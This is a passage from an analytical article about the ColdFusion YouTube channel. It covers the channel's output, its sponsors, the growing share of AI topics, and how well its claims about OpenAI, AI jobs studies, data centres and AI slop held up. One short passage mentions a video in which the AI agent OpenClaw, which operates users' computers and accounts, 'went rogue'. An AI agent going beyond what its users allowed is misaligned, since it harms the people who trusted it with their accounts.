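The volunteer-edited database TheTVDB lists 34 videos in its *Season 2025*, or 2.8 a month. OutlierKit estimates 3.3 a month. The channel's total rose from 535 videos in mid-July 2025 to 588 in mid-October 2026, or 3.5 a month, so TheTVDB's list may be missing a few. CreatorDB's figure of 2.1 uploads a week is far too high, and the same page puts the latest upload 20 days earlier.

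Three a month is a fast pace for this kind of video. At the research times Altraide gave in 2017, the research alone for three company histories could take about six weeks. Many of the newer videos cover current news, which needs much less research, and the extra people must help.

CreatorDB lists five recent sponsors: Brilliant and Boot.dev, which teach mathematics and programming; the financial app Revolut; the earphone maker Raycon; and DeleteMe, which removes personal data from the web. The description of the June 2026 video opens with a discount offer from Brilliant. OutlierKit estimates that the channel earns $15,000 to $49,000 a month, including $12,000 to $16,000 from YouTube advertising. Sponsors would then pay anything from almost nothing to twice as much as YouTube does. These are outsiders' estimates from public data, and the range is too wide to show whether sponsors or YouTube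 pay more.

### How much of it is about AI

OutlierKit's software sorted 120 recent videos into five groups. The largest, with 38 videos, covers the AI industry, AI tools and scepticism about them. Corporate failures come next with 28, followed by economics and generational issues (22), technology history and gadgets (18), and fraud (14). At the channel's current pace, 120 videos go back about three years, so the sample includes videos from before 2025. The groups overlap, since a video about trouble at OpenAI could go under AI or corporate failures.

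Ten of the 34 titles on the 2025 list concern AI, counting one about robots. That is 29%, close to OutlierKit's 32%. The others cover subjects such as Vietnam's economy, thorium reactors, an artificial heart and the Peter Principle, the idea that companies promote people until they reach a job they do badly.

AI's share of the channel's videos seems to have grown in early 2026. Summify lists seven videos between January and 9 April, and four are about AI. A fifth covers the shortage of computer memory, to which AI data centres contributed. The list is incomplete, and people who use an AI tool to summarise videos may be especially likely to pick ones about AI.

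Videos about bad news do well on ColdFusion. OutlierKit lists nine recent videos that did unusually well, and every title is about a failure, a shortage or a crime. Most of the channel's recent titles are gloomy, so this doesn't prove a cheerful video would do worse, but Altraide has little reason to try one.

The titles also change. At least six videos from the second half of 2025 have different names on TheTVDB and Summify. For example, "The Metaverse: A $70 Billion Disaster" became "The Metaverse Only Has 900 Users", and "The Worst Tech Product of the Century" became "The AI Device Nobody Asked For". This makes one of the channel's more popular AI videos, "The AI Industry is a Complete Mess", hard to identify. OutlierKit lists it with 1.5 million views but no date, and the title doesn't appear on TheTVDB or Summify. It could be a separate video or a new name for one of the others, and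 the title is too general to reveal much about the argument.

### *OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble*

Altraide's most-watched recent video about AI, *OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble*, came out on 21 February 2026 and had 2.2 million views by October. TheTVDB's entry (2026) gives its length as 22 minutes and reproduces its description, in which OpenAI is "losing 10s of billions of dollars". The best outline of the argument is Summify's machine-written summary, but it spells the name of Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, as "Johnny IV", so it may have garbled other details.

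The video starts from OpenAI's announcement on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Sam Altman had earlier called ads a last resort, and the video treats the change as a sign of financial stress. OpenAI may be under stress, but the change is weak evidence of it. Google and Meta became two of the richest companies in the world by showing ads to people who don't pay, and most ChatGPT users don't pay either.

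The video then divides OpenAI's troubles into four: limits to scaling, lost market share, money, and distrust of Altman's leadership. It ends with a question to viewers about whether OpenAI will survive.

The video's main financial evidence is a report in The Information, a technology news site, on internal OpenAI documents that forecast a $14 billion loss for 2026. The video also says the company could go bankrupt by 2027. OpenAI had promised to spend more than $1 trillion on infrastructure over eight years, an average of $125 billion a year, while its recurring revenue was about $13 billion.

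OpenAI raised $122 billion within weeks, almost nine times the forecast loss. Altraide covered this in a follow-up on 9 April. According to Summify's *OpenAI Kills Sora then Descends into Chaos*, he objected that much of the funding was circular. Nvidia, for example, invested $30 billion and sells chips to OpenAI. If OpenAI spends the money on those chips, Nvidia gets it back as sales, and no outside customer has paid for anything. This is a fair reason not to treat the round as proof that the business works, but OpenAI can still use the chips.

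As of December 2026, OpenAI is still operating, and bankruptcy by 2027 looks much less likely than the video suggested. The underlying worry has held up better. In late April, Fortune's *OpenAI* page carried a headline about a dispute between Altman and the company's finance chief over a missed revenue target, and in December Fortune reported that revenue growth was stagnating. The follow-up also said investors preferred Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Anthropic went public in November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press.

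According to the video, ChatGPT's market share fell from about 86% to 65% in a year as Google's Gemini and other rivals grew. ChatGPT could have lost that share without losing users if the whole market grew by about a third over the same year.

The broader claim, that OpenAI no longer had a comfortable lead, was right. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three weeks earlier it had ranked another Google model first, when that model was open only to selected users. OpenAI is now one of three strong competitors, a weaker position than it had in 2022 but not a collapse.

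In February, the video's list of product failures included Sora, the video generator that Altraide and Akkas had discussed on their podcast, and a hardware device that OpenAI was developing with Ive. Including the device was a forecast, because OpenAI had not released it.

The judgement on Sora was right. By the April follow-up, OpenAI had shut the app down, reportedly surprising Disney, which had a billion-dollar deal with the company. The follow-up cites a Forbes estimate that Sora cost up to $15 million a day to run and a TechCrunch report that it had earned $2.1 million in total. At that rate, its revenue would have covered about three and a half hours of running costs. The $15 million is an outside estimate and an upper limit, but even at a tenth of that cost, the revenue would have covered less than a day and a half.

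The video is weakest on scaling, the practice of improving AI models by making them bigger and training them on more data. Scaling had worked well from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the video points to Orion, a larger OpenAI model that, according to Summify, failed to outperform GPT-4. It cites the computer scientist Cal Newport for the view that bigger models may no longer be much smarter, and a New York Times article by Cade Metz to suggest that many researchers thought human-level AI might remain out of reach for now.

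OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The model beat GPT-4 on many tests, but by less than people had hoped, so the example is evidence of diminishing returns from this one method, not of a plateau in AI. The example was also a year old, and by then companies were already getting large gains from a different method, training models to reason through a problem before answering.

AI kept improving quickly in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Such results don't show that larger models alone were enough, and the video did include the caveat that new methods might get past the limits of scaling. But a viewer who concluded in February that AI had more or less stopped improving would have been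 badly wrong by the end of the year.

On trust, the February video relies on insiders who accused Altman of misleading OpenAI's board before it briefly removed him in 2023. The April video adds a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and interviews. Both videos retell other people's reporting, and some of the harshest remarks come from anonymous sources.

### "Just not yet"

The clearest short statement of the channel's view of AI is in the description on TheTVDB's page for *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)*, a 13-minute video from 13 February 2026. According to the description, people have called AI one of the most transformative technologies of the century, and "That may be so, but just not yet." Altraide does not argue that AI is useless. The study compared humans and AI on paid work, so "jobs" in the video's title seems to mean individual assignments, not occupations.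 The failure rate describes only the models that the researchers tested, so a figure like this goes out of date quickly.

A 31 March description on TheTVDB, *How The Internet's Favourite AI Employee Went Rogue* (2026), takes a similar line on OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts. According to the description, the saga showed that such agents "can be the future but also a huge disaster". Altraide's videos generally look at what happens when companies or users rely on AI too early. This is a reasonable subject, but it tends to produce a list of failures.

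The evidence is mostly journalism. *Why Companies Are Regretting Laying off Humans for AI* reposts one video's description, including its list of sources. The video appears to be the one TheTVDB lists as "Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong" and dates to 30 September 2025. The list has 23 links, but three are repeats. Eight of the remaining 20 go to one British newspaper, The Telegraph, and two go to Reddit threads about stories already on the list.

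One of those stories is an MIT report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The list links to Fortune's article about the report and a Reddit discussion of it, but not to the report itself. This is weaker sourcing than in the SoftBank history, for which Altraide used an annual report. The difference matters here because a pilot can fail when the software makes mistakes, but also when employees never use it or nobody measures the savings, and only the software's mistakes are much evidence of what AI can do.

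On 8 June 2026 Altraide turned to data centres in *Why Building AI Data Centres Isn’t Working Anymore*. According to the description reproduced on TheTVDB (2026), 50% of projects face delay or cancellation, and the boom is "starting to falter". Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still planned to increase their capital spending from about $410 billion in 2025 to as much as about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures that Fortune published in October. Both could be true, since a company can spend more than ever while local opposition or a lack of electricity delays many of its sites.

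### Slop

The June 2026 video *YouTube is Already 20% AI Slop* covers the use of AI that most directly affects Altraide's own business. "Slop" means low-effort, machine-made content that exists to earn money. The 20% comes from a study by Kapwing, which makes video-editing software. According to Summify's *YouTube is Already 20% AI Slop*, Kapwing estimated the share of slop in what YouTube shows to new accounts, although the title implies a share of all YouTube videos. YouTube has no data on a new user's tastes, so someone who has watched documentaries for years may see far less slop.

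The video's argument is more careful than its title. It describes people who copy a transcript, have a chatbot rewrite it and generate new footage, and an automated system that can turn out 30 videos a day. It also criticises YouTube's attempts to fix the problem, because the automated checks had wrongly shut down human creators, including a stop-motion cookery channel and a 3D animator. YouTube had begun labelling AI-made videos automatically in May 2026 while still offering creators its own AI video tools. In the video's description, Altraide welcomes the fact that "something is finally being done about it" and links to his appearance in another video about AI slop and the football World Cup.

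In the video, Altraide accepts some uses of generative AI. As an example of someone using AI to carry out an idea, he cites the AI artist Simon Meyer, who storyboards each shot before generating it. But he objects to automating the thinking as well. He has a stake in this, since ColdFusion's format of narrated archive footage is one of the easiest for an automated channel to imitate.
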